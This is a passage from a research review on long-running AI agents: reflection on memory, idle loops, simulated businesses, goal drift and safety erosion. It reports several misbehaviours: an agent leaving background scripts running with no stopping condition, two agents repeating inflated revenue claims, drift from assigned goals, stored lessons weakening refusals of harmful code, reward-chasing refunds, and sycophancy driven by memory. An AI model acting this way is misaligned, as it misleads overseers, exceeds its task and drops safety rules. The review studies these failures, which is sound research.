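This single correction shows that dreaming can fix a false note, but not how often it does. It was possible because the transcripts contained outside evidence, the game's own output, which the agent had earlier misread. A model can use a transcript to check where a building stands, but often can't use it to check why something happened. In the upload example, a model that compares the 10-megabyte rule with the transcript of the timeout will find no conflict.

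### Organising documents that remain available

In a larger test, Anthropic had Opus 5 agents build a wiki covering about 350,000 files (420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 dreaming sessions, each continuing from the last, the agents wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original files. Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions.

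| What the model could use | Share of grading criteria met |
| --- | --- |
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki together | 61% |

In this study, the memory improved over many rounds of rewriting, unlike the memories that declined in other studies. But the agents could reread the original files in every session, and they were summarising documents rather than drawing lessons from their own behaviour. The wiki alone also never performed as well as search.

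Adding the wiki to search gained eight points, equivalent to two more complete answers out of 25. It also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, but building the wiki used tokens. If the build used 100 million, for example, the system would have to answer 5,000 questions to save that many.

The wiki helped more when the answer was spread over several files. On 24 questions about a corporate merger, more than half of which needed several files, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a single file often contained the relevant fact, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case the wiki grew to 203 kilobytes, although the ten documents it described took up only 115.

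In another legal task, reflection improved how memory was built. Several agents had written to one shared table of contract terms and overwritten each other's work, so the brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude reviewed the failures against a scoring list and changed the instructions for building the wiki. A single agent then wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word, which reduced rewriting, and coverage rose.

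In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post from the company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that dreaming adds nothing for strong models that can search their own event logs. Anthropic's results on the merger questions are evidence that this isn't true in general. The benefit of dreaming probably depends on how many records the model has to combine.

### Reviewing reasoning without an outside check

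Without answers, transcripts or documents to check against, a model can only reread its own reasoning. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to could make the results worse. Kamoi and colleagues later reviewed the research and found no successful self-correction based on feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

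Some arithmetic explains how a review can do harm. Let a be the share of stored entries that are correct, f the chance that a review fixes a wrong entry, and d the chance that it damages a correct one. After one review, the share of correct entries is

a′ = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f

Reflection makes the memory more accurate only if (1 − a)f is larger than a·d, where a is the fraction of entries that are correct, f is the fraction of wrong entries the model fixes, and d is the fraction of correct entries it damages. When 90% of entries are correct, the model has to fix wrong ones at more than nine times the rate at which it damages correct ones.

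Suppose each review corrects a fraction f of the wrong entries in a memory store and makes a fraction d of the correct entries wrong. If f and d stay the same, repeated reviews move the share of correct entries towards f / (f + d). With f = 0.10 and d = 0.02, this is 83%, so reviews improve a store only if it starts below that level. After ten reviews, a store that starts at 60% rises to 77%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 85%.

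More capable models don't necessarily have a higher f. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they do make are harder for them to fix.

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error and still doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

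1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message, but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer, has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often find the mistake when prompted to look.

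The 14 models were not reasoning models, whose training data contains far more examples of self-correction. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

A dreaming run reads old notes as input in a new session, which might avoid some of the blind spot. *Cross-Context Review* proposes separate review sessions for this reason, though it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A new session still uses the same weights, so the same wrong explanation may seem plausible again. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the author's blind spots, and that internal feedback can't identify information the model lacks.

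Developers can instead have a separate evaluator do the review. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, quotes Anthropic's engineers, who found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a model critical of its own work. Training can also help. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes methods that use reinforcement learning to teach self-correction, but these change the model's weights.

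In newer models, a second attempt can raise scores without improving reasoning. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), it raised the scores of two large models, Hy3 and Nemotron, by 8 to 27.5 percentage points in three tests. But accuracy didn't change on questions where both attempts contained a readable answer. The gains came from fixing the format, probably because many first attempts ran out of tokens before stating an answer. The tests were exploratory, with at most 200 questions each, but they show why an evaluation should separate better reasoning from better formatting.

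### Testing a lesson before storing it

An idle agent could test its lessons as well as reread them. To check the upload rule, it could send a 40-megabyte file in one piece to a test folder on the same server. If the file arrives, the rule is wrong.

Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, turn this idea into a memory system. When an action fails, a model proposes up to four small changes to it. The software returns to the state before the failure, tries each change and scores the result from 0 to 1. It can store a change only if

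score of the changed action − score of the original action > a set minimum

Suppose a user asks for people aged at least 18, but the agent's query contains "age > 18". The system tries "age >= 18" on the same database. If the result improves, it can store the correction with a condition that it applies only when the request includes the boundary value. On later tasks, a small trained network chooses one stored correction or none.

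With the model gpt-oss-120b, this raised scores by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and database queries. In a comparison across four subjects, a ReAct agent averaged 39.0 without memory and 57.5 with CounterMem. Four older memory designs averaged between 29.7 and 40.7.

CounterMem differs from those designs in several ways, including its trained selector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of testing. Pu and colleagues measured that value more directly by removing the tests, and the gains shrank. They also found that a tested correction could do harm when applied in the wrong place. For example, "age >= 18" is a mistake when the request is for people over 18.

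The method needs a reliable checker and a state the software can restore. Code and databases often provide both, but an agent can't unsend an email to find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

A lesson can lead to new mistakes even when the model that wrote it knew the correct answer. *Hippo* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to find a user's code repositories with more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was that none existed. The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if nothing passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each, although suitable repositories existed.

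The answer had confirmed the outcome of the original task but not the method. A later version hid the answer from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. Its lesson explained how to sort the repositories and check their stars, and the agent then succeeded in every attempt at the same three tasks. Because two things changed at once, the comparison can't show which mattered.

When an agent can't rerun a task, other models can review the lesson it drew. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, the first two vote on them, and the system stores only the lessons that both approve. The models see the task's rules and tool feedback, but not the correct answers.

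On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, an agent succeeded on 76.4% of tasks without memory, 77.7% with lessons from ordinary self-reflection and 86.6% with the approved lessons. A method that also made four attempts per task but used a single model is a fairer comparison, and it reached 82.3%. These main results come from the same tasks that produced the lessons, so they may overstate the benefit on new tasks.

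Human annotators found that 22% of the lessons from ordinary self-reflection endorsed an error the agent had made, compared with 5% of those that passed the vote. To test the vote itself, Zhu and colleagues applied it to a fixed set of candidate lessons, 80% of which were correct. It rejected 88% of the wrong lessons and kept 82% of the correct ones, so 96.5% of the stored lessons were correct. This is good evidence that different models can filter each other's lessons, but the models can still agree on a mistake, particularly if the transcript supports several explanations.

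*PREPING* (2026) applies a similar filter to agents that invent practice tasks before they have any real ones. A validator model judges whether each task is possible and whether the agent completed it, and impossible tasks don't enter the memory that guides later work.

### Why some memories improve while others decline

Outside checks are the best-tested explanation. CounterMem's gains shrank without them, and in the earlier study by Xiong and colleagues, memory helped more when episodes were chosen using correct answers than when a language model chose them. But in the ARC-AGI Stream tests, memory got worse even though the agent received correct solutions. Those solutions confirmed the episodes but not the lessons the model wrote about them. In CL-Bench, the agent could also test its earlier lessons on each new question. This difference may explain the opposite results, but no experiment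 has isolated it.

Researchers have only partly tested the value of keeping raw records. Raw episodes beat rewritten lessons in some of the earlier experiments, and Anthropic's wiki worked best alongside the original files. Neither result shows how much transcripts help reflection correct mistakes. The Pokémon test compared a memory before and after dreaming, but did not test dreaming without transcripts.

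CL-Bench provides some evidence that stronger models are better at correcting mistakes through reflection, since newer models wrote better-supported notes under the same conditions. However, memory raised Opus 5's score by about 0.26 and Opus 5.5's by only 0.18, although Opus 5.5 scored higher than Opus 5 when neither had memory. Strong models can also lose earlier gains, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did when they managed their own memory over 400 steps.

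Short runs can miss a decline that appears only after many updates, but a long run doesn't by itself cause one. Pu and colleagues compared CounterMem with ReasoningBank, which stores strategies from past attempts, after 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks. CounterMem's score on new tasks kept rising, while ReasoningBank's rose and then fell.

Finally, a memory can fail to help even if its lessons are correct. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in the Continual-ARC benchmark. The software chose six memory entries before it received each puzzle, and included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when one was available. Further reflection on the rules would not have fixed this, because the fault was in how the software selected them.

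## What do agents do when left running with little or no work?

Agents have the least to check their reflections against when they have no work. They mostly keep writing. Depending largely on the model, they invent projects, test themselves or theorise about their own nature. Agents that have a business to run but nothing urgent to do can instead fail by writing sensible plans and not carrying them out.

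### Ten cycles without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. Every cycle began with a prompt telling the model, "You have no external task and can do what you want." The model's last message in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The agent had a persistent memory but could not run code. It could write to a human operator, who answered but could not write first.

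Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Building projects | Testing itself | Theorising about its own nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 run shows how far a project can go without an outside check. The agent studied ant colonies and invented a search algorithm in which "negative pheromones" repel ants from bad routes. It wrote equations for the algorithm and a Python simulation. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code in text, found four bugs, and predicted that its method would fail much less often than the baseline. The bugs may be real, but the prediction was never tested. If a later rewrite of the agent's memory recorded the prediction as a result, the memory would describe an experiment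 that never took place.

A Gemini agent did get a test result, and explained it away. It had predicted that it would begin cycle 9 by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems, but it began by reading its own notes. The agent recorded that the "meta-action was consistent with my nature". For its next test, it predicted only that its first action would be some form of internal reflection, which is much harder to get wrong.

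An Opus agent theorising about its identity had linked its own situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. After the operator questioned the link, the agent noted its "tendency toward aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to more empirical theories. This outside check worked, but it also means that the runs were not free of outside influence. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, Opus 4.1 sent 7.7 and Gemini sent 5.3. The other three models averaged 2.3 or fewer and produced all seven project-building runs. The operator's replies may have encouraged the agents to examine themselves, or models that write about themselves may ask more questions.

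### What those runs can show

The differences between models are probably real. If all six models had the same tendencies, with probabilities of 7/18, 4/18 and 7/18 for the three patterns, any one model would show a single pattern in all three of its runs with probability 0.13. The chance of at least three of the six doing so, as GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 did, would be about 3%.

It is much less certain how fixed each model's habit is. A model that builds projects only 60% of the time would still have a 22% chance of doing so in all three runs. Szeider also ran five of the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.15 or 0.2, which makes repeated runs more alike by reducing randomness.

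The sixth model, Grok 4, ran at temperature 0 and was still the least consistent, so low randomness can't be the whole explanation. Szeider also drew up the three categories from the same runs they describe.

The prompt also limits what the experiment can show. It describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and requires it to choose what to explore, so an agent that did nothing would be disobeying. The experiment therefore shows how models fill time when asked to, not whether they would start anything unasked. A dreaming job's instruction is also much narrower than this prompt.

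Ten cycles is also a short run, since an agent that wakes every half hour completes them in five hours. Szeider's software had a safeguard for longer runs, which used embeddings to compare the meaning of the agent's reflections across cycles. The agent received a moderate warning above 70% similarity and a strong one above 80%, but it was free to continue. The warnings rarely appeared within ten cycles, so the study provides little evidence about how often agents get stuck on one topic over weeks. A high score also wouldn't prove that an agent was stuck, because an agent making steady progress on one project writes similar reflections too.

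The study's final test is relevant when a new model takes over an old memory. Szeider had each of the six models continue all 18 histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a human's). Grok 4 gave itself 1.0 when it continued its own histories and an average of 9.3 when it continued Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5 never averaged above 3.7. The ratings show that some models readily adopt a self-description from text they inherit, but are not evidence that any model has experiences.

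### Models talking to each other

Two copies of one model can also form a loop, since each reads what the other has just written. Anthropic described such conversations in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on tests of the model. The card, as quoted by Nautilus, calls the pull towards consciousness and spiritual themes a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state", meaning a pattern that the conversations kept settling into. Anthropic had not trained for it. In *Claude Finds God*, the interview with Bowman and Fish, the interviewer compares the end point to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism.

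When the models could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but had not reached the spiritual stage. That stage therefore depended partly on a set-up that kept the conversation going after the models would have ended it. An idle loop on a timer likewise keeps an agent running after it would have stopped.

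Anthropic later repeated the exercise with newer models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, from an unofficial web edition of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports each model's most common topic across 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

| Model | Commonest topic | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
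| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | about 50% |

With 200 conversations, random error is at most about 7 percentage points either way, so the topic does vary between models. One would expect this if such loops drift towards each model's prior, but the shares don't show whether the models drifted to a topic or began with it. The variation also suggests that Szeider's split by model is not limited to the models of 2025, although these tests cover only Claude, and in conversation rather than with a stored memory.

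The same behaviour appeared in a working business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent called Claudius ran small office shops, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. In phase two, staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

In one exchange, Cash announced that the business had gone from $0 to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes and had an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius repeated the claim as a list of completion metrics and added that 27 notes recorded the journey. The shops were on two continents, in San Francisco, New York and London. A consolidation job that read this transcript would find two agents agreeing on the figures, though one had only repeated what the other said.

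Anthropic eventually reduced the night-time talk with firmer prompts. It does not report the cost of those nights separately. It suspects that Cash, the chief executive, did more harm than good. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic also notes that Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. The more useful changes included better tools and requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

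### Plans that nobody carries out

Agents with an open-ended job have a goal, but on many days nothing forces them to act. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested such agents on running a simulated vending machine. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a run lasts roughly 2,000 messages, and the sequel, Vending-Bench 2, covers a full simulated year with suppliers who may act against the agent. In the original, failures typically began when an agent misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived early. The agent then went off on a tangent or abandoned the business. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, had runs that failed badly. The models generally stagnated well after their context windows had filled up, so a full context window didn't explain the failures.

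In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran the farms, roasters and shops of a simulated coffee trade for 90 days, and the model under test controlled one roaster. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept writing coherent assessments and plans but repeatedly chose to wait for the next day. Sugiura and colleagues call this failure *idle drift*. It began on about days 26, 66 and 25 of the three runs, and the agent spent an average of 40 days only waiting. Of the six other models, five had no idle days and Kimi K2.6 averaged four.

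Haiku 4.5 lost $630 on average, while GPT-5.5 earned $3,109 and a program that never acted lost $2,765. The idle agent was also the cheapest to run, at $9.60 in model fees per run compared with $79.30 for GPT-5.5. A spending limit would therefore never catch this failure. (With all six firms included, a run cost about $250.)

The cause is unclear. Once an agent's history passed 160,000 tokens, the software summarised the middle and kept the latest 20 steps in full. After enough idle days, those steps could all be decisions to wait, and a model that tends to continue the pattern in its history would wait again. Nobody has tested this explanation. Sugiura and colleagues had also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning to save time and money, which may have contributed. In a later version of the benchmark, a low reasoning setting reduced income for six of eight newer models.

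A longer simulation shows a similar decline in more models. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), eight models ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, with a chance to act every 12 hours. Half of the 48 completed runs used a minimal agent design, and half used Hermes, an agent framework that adds memory, planning and code tools. The share of chances that Qwen3.7-Max used fell from 68% in the first quarter to 23% in the last with the minimal design, and from 62% to 37% with Hermes. One Kimi K2.6 agent concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then took no action at 355 of its remaining 523 chances, although it still had workable options.

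Three people with no online selling experience finished with an average of 217,610 yuan, while the best combination of model and framework reached 59,460. In six of the 16 combinations, the agent did worse than a simple program that checked the shop every day and replaced weak products.

Inactivity does not explain the whole gap. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, used only 22% of its chances to act in its least active 30 days, while GPT-5.6 Sol with the minimal design was active almost throughout and earned less. A failing shop may also give an agent fewer reasons to act, so poor business could cause some of the inactivity.

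Shi and colleagues also found false beliefs in the agents' memories. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent inferred that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, but in the simulation, demand for one product doesn't depend on how many others the shop lists. The agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. An agent following such a rule can always find something to remove, because some product is always the weakest. Across its three Hermes runs, the model made 261 calls to its memory tool and labelled its hypotheses as validated or rejected, but the labels didn't prevent the mistake.

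A Qwen3.7-Max agent made a simpler error. On day 282, with 83 days left, it wrongly recalled that the simulation would end on day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the shop. It corrected the belief only after day 285 had passed. The agent could not avoid this outside check, but nothing forced the Opus agent to test its theory about customers.

Hermes also has a form of idle reflection, a background review that periodically turns the agent's record into a named skill and later edits it. The review produced 18 skills in 17 of the 24 Hermes runs, and agents reused 17 of them. Some skills went through 20 edits. Shi and colleagues found that the quality ranged from rules revised with cited evidence to disorganised, duplicated notes. Agents with Hermes ended with 53% more assets on average, but the framework's other tools may account for much of that.

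### Loops that run up costs

Waking an agent costs money even when it has nothing to do. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had no assigned task, but each model call drew on a limited budget, and an agent that ran out would stop. At first the software woke an agent every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Dozens of these wake-ups came at night, and the agent did little except go back to sleep. At a few cents each, they used up most of the daily budget.

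The researchers lengthened the interval, but no agent earned enough to continue before the starting balance of $600 ran out. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, an agent called sami sold a book of its essays for $5, a third of the daily allowance. This was the first income any of the agents had earned unaided.

The agents became more active without prompting after the researchers changed their instructions. OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on, included instructions stating that agents had no independent goals and encouraging them to stay silent when idle. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed both instructions and told the agents they were artificial life. The number of messages that didn't follow someone else's message then rose steeply. Other parts of the system also changed during the run, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from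 the new wording.

Each agent also developed its own subjects. The researchers measured how easily they could tell the agents apart by the content of their writing. For text the agents wrote on their own, the measure rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above where it started. In conversation it stayed near zero, because the agents fell into a shared style. One agent, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music, at a rate of at least twelve a day. Topic fixation would look like this from outside, though specialising is not necessarily a fault.

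OpenClaw agents behaved quite differently in a two-week test reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The software woke them every 30 minutes by default, but they rarely used the wake-ups to pursue projects and usually asked people for detailed instructions instead. Faults in the scheduling software explain part of this, and OpenClaw's standing instructions may explain more. The contrast with OpenLife suggests that Szeider's results might also change with a different prompt.

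Two agents, Ash and Flux, began a long exchange only after one of the researchers explicitly told them to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They continued for at least nine days, during which they designed a protocol for coordinating agents and stored it as a skill. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. The whole exchange used about 60,000 tokens, fewer than the roughly 90,000 that the agent under test in CoffeeBench took in per step on average.

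Background processes are a more persistent problem because they keep running after the conversation ends. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. When asked about doing this for ten files, it correctly listed wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later as problems. But it left the two existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

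In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. It posted its source code for the other copy to compare, and took about six minutes to clear up the confusion. Ash had noticed the mistake but did not step in. An agent that can't recognise its own words may also double-count them as evidence.

### What operators' stories are worth

Many accounts of long-running agents come from the people who run them. They show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In an interview with Latent Space, Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, describes Claude trying to call the FBI over a fee of $2 a day. People repeat that story because it is strange, while an agent that does nothing for a month is less likely to be reported, even if it loses more money.

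The number of agents also affects how many stories of failure appear. If 100,000 people run an agent and one in a thousand has a spectacular failure each month, there will be 100 new stories a month, even though 99.9% of users have no such failure in that time.

Operators can also misread why agents keep talking. Shapira and colleagues designed their looping test after an earlier incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other. The owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been joining in every few messages to prompt the agents to write more.

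Accounts in an agent's own voice need even more caution. In the blog post *Idle Drift*, Claudius describes reading about CoffeeBench and recognising its own worst habit. A language model can easily produce such a confession after reading about a fault, whether or not it has that fault. The agent's logs would be better evidence, because they would show how many days it made a plan and then did nothing.

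## Can reflection change an agent's goals and rules?

The facts an agent relies on, the goal it pursues and the rules it follows can all change while its weights stay fixed. Several experiments show that lessons from past tasks can weaken an agent's rules, even when every task was harmless. There is much less evidence that reflection changes an agent's goal.

Suppose the agent that uploads reports has a note that the client's server rejects large files, an instruction to deliver every report on time, and a rule to ask before it sends a file to a new address. A bad rewrite can make the note false, which changes what the agent takes to be fact. It can also turn "deliver every report on time" into "keep every file under 10 MB", which replaces the goal with a means of reaching it. Or it can leave the rule about new addresses in place but add a lesson that clients give better ratings when nobody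 asks them questions, which gives the agent a reason to ignore the rule.

An agent's facts and lessons are kept in its memory store. Its goal usually comes from the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, but an agent that works for weeks also restates the goal in plans that it edits itself. Some designs add a self-description. For example, the open-source system in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) keeps the agent's personality, values and behavioural limits in a file called SOUL.md, and a log of its interactions in MEMORY.md. Other rules, such as refusing to write malicious code, come mostly from the model's training and aren't stored in a file. Changes to memory can't delete those rules, but they can make the model less likely to follow them.

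### Goal drift in a long session

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual move away from its assigned goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it with a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and each stock served only one of these goals. The researchers tried to make the agent drift in two ways, separately and together.

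- Pressure: over 30 simulated quarters, emails and news articles argued for the other goal, but never ordered the agent to switch.
- Goal switching: the agent had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 quarters as a means to its real goal, cutting emissions. It then had to notice that this phase was over and spend ten quarters on emissions.

They compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no profit phase:

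drift through action = share of budget invested in the right stocks (baseline) − same share (test)

drift through inaction = share of portfolio still in the wrong stocks at the end (test) − same share (baseline)

Negative values count as zero. If the agent invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test, its drift through action is 0.2. If high-emission stocks make up 5% of the final portfolio in the baseline run and 50% in the test, its drift through inaction is 0.45.

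With an ordinary system prompt, the four models' scores for action under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A firmer prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only" goal reduced drift in every case.

Even with the firmer prompt, goal switching was harder. Three of the four models drifted more the longer they had pursued profit, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But after 64 quarters of profit-seeking, with pressure added, it failed to sell most of the stocks it already held, so its score for inaction was 0.72. The other models also tended to drift more through inaction than through action.

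Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an agent comes to treat a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal. At the end of each run, they asked the agent to state its goal. After goal switching alone, agents that had drifted nearly always described a mix of profit and low emissions. With pressure added, three of the models sometimes named only profit.

This could be intrinsification, or the agent could be imitating its earlier responses. In another test, Arike and colleagues replaced those responses with random strings. The more of these the context contained, the worse the agent did, and the models that had drifted most before tended to get worse by the most. Copying random strings does not mean the agent has adopted a new goal, so an agent that keeps holding profitable stocks may also only be continuing the pattern in its context. The researchers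 treat this result as suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

### Drift inherited from an earlier history

Newer models resist pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed on its goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave each model a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had the model continue for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

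Their goal-switching test reversed the two goals, so the agent had to cut emissions first and then return to its real goal, profit. When the inherited history included a 32-quarter emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the other models spent new money on profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. Some of this may be misunderstanding rather than drift. After inheriting the history with pressure, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only if the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

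In another test, the researchers had an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. Correcting an agent's instructions may therefore not be enough if the model still reads a long record of following the old ones.

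The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients by insurance status while messages urged it to rank them by medical need, most models recovered from an inherited history. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Menon and colleagues also gave them complete histories, which resemble raw episodes more than the short lessons an idle loop writes.

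### Weaker safety behaviour after ordinary work

The evidence on rules comes from agents that do write lessons. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software bugs three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With them in its context, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. It neither refused nor carried out the remaining 25%.

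A second experiment tested whether agents can learn the wrong rule from stored successes. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In one medical case, the agent had received good feedback for offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. The seven models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the memories. The experiment shows that models will follow a misleading record of success, but it doesn't measure how often agents produce such records, because the researchers wrote the histories by hand.

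They also let a customer-service agent build its own history over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour on ten test questions was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to associate refunds with high ratings. The rating was an outside check, but it measured customer satisfaction, not whether the refund was justified. This was one simulation with a small test, so the timing could easily differ in another run.

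Shao and colleagues suggest that agents rely on past experience uncritically. Telling the coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovered little more than a quarter of the loss. The same instruction lowered unsafe behaviour in the handwritten cases from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Seven models drew lessons only from harmless web or household tasks, then faced harmful ones. On all three safety benchmarks, every model carried out more harmful tasks with its lessons than without them. On BrowserART, a test of web agents, the increase ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17% to 23%) to 14 for two of the Qwen models. When the agents kept learning during the test, the share of harmful tasks they carried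 out rose early and did not return to its starting level.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases where a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons described how to complete a task, such as how to open a container and put something inside, and included no reason to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made GPT-4o less safe, although each was harmless on its own.

In some cases, however, the lesson had only fixed the format of the agent's output, so the agent could now complete a harmful task it had previously failed for technical reasons. This part of the decline reflects greater ability rather than a weaker rule. Such cases made up at most 17% of cases on BrowserART but 18% to 39% on the household benchmark.

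Adding refusals of earlier harmful tasks to GPT-4o's memory led it to carry out fewer harmful tasks, but it also succeeded on fewer harmless ones. Lessons from harmful tasks that the agent had completed made it less safe.

### Agreement with remembered opinions

A personal assistant remembers what its user believes, including false beliefs. Agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy is called *sycophancy*. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or defended a principle that would justify an immoral act, and then asked the model a related multiple-choice question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems that extract short statements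 from a conversation and supply them later.

| What GPT-5.2 could read | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The effect was small for science and medicine but large for moral questions, where Mem0 reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 55.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

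Much of the difference comes from what the memory systems leave out. Mem0 mainly stores what the user said, so the rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the conversation had supported the user's moral view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which also stores some of what the assistant said, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

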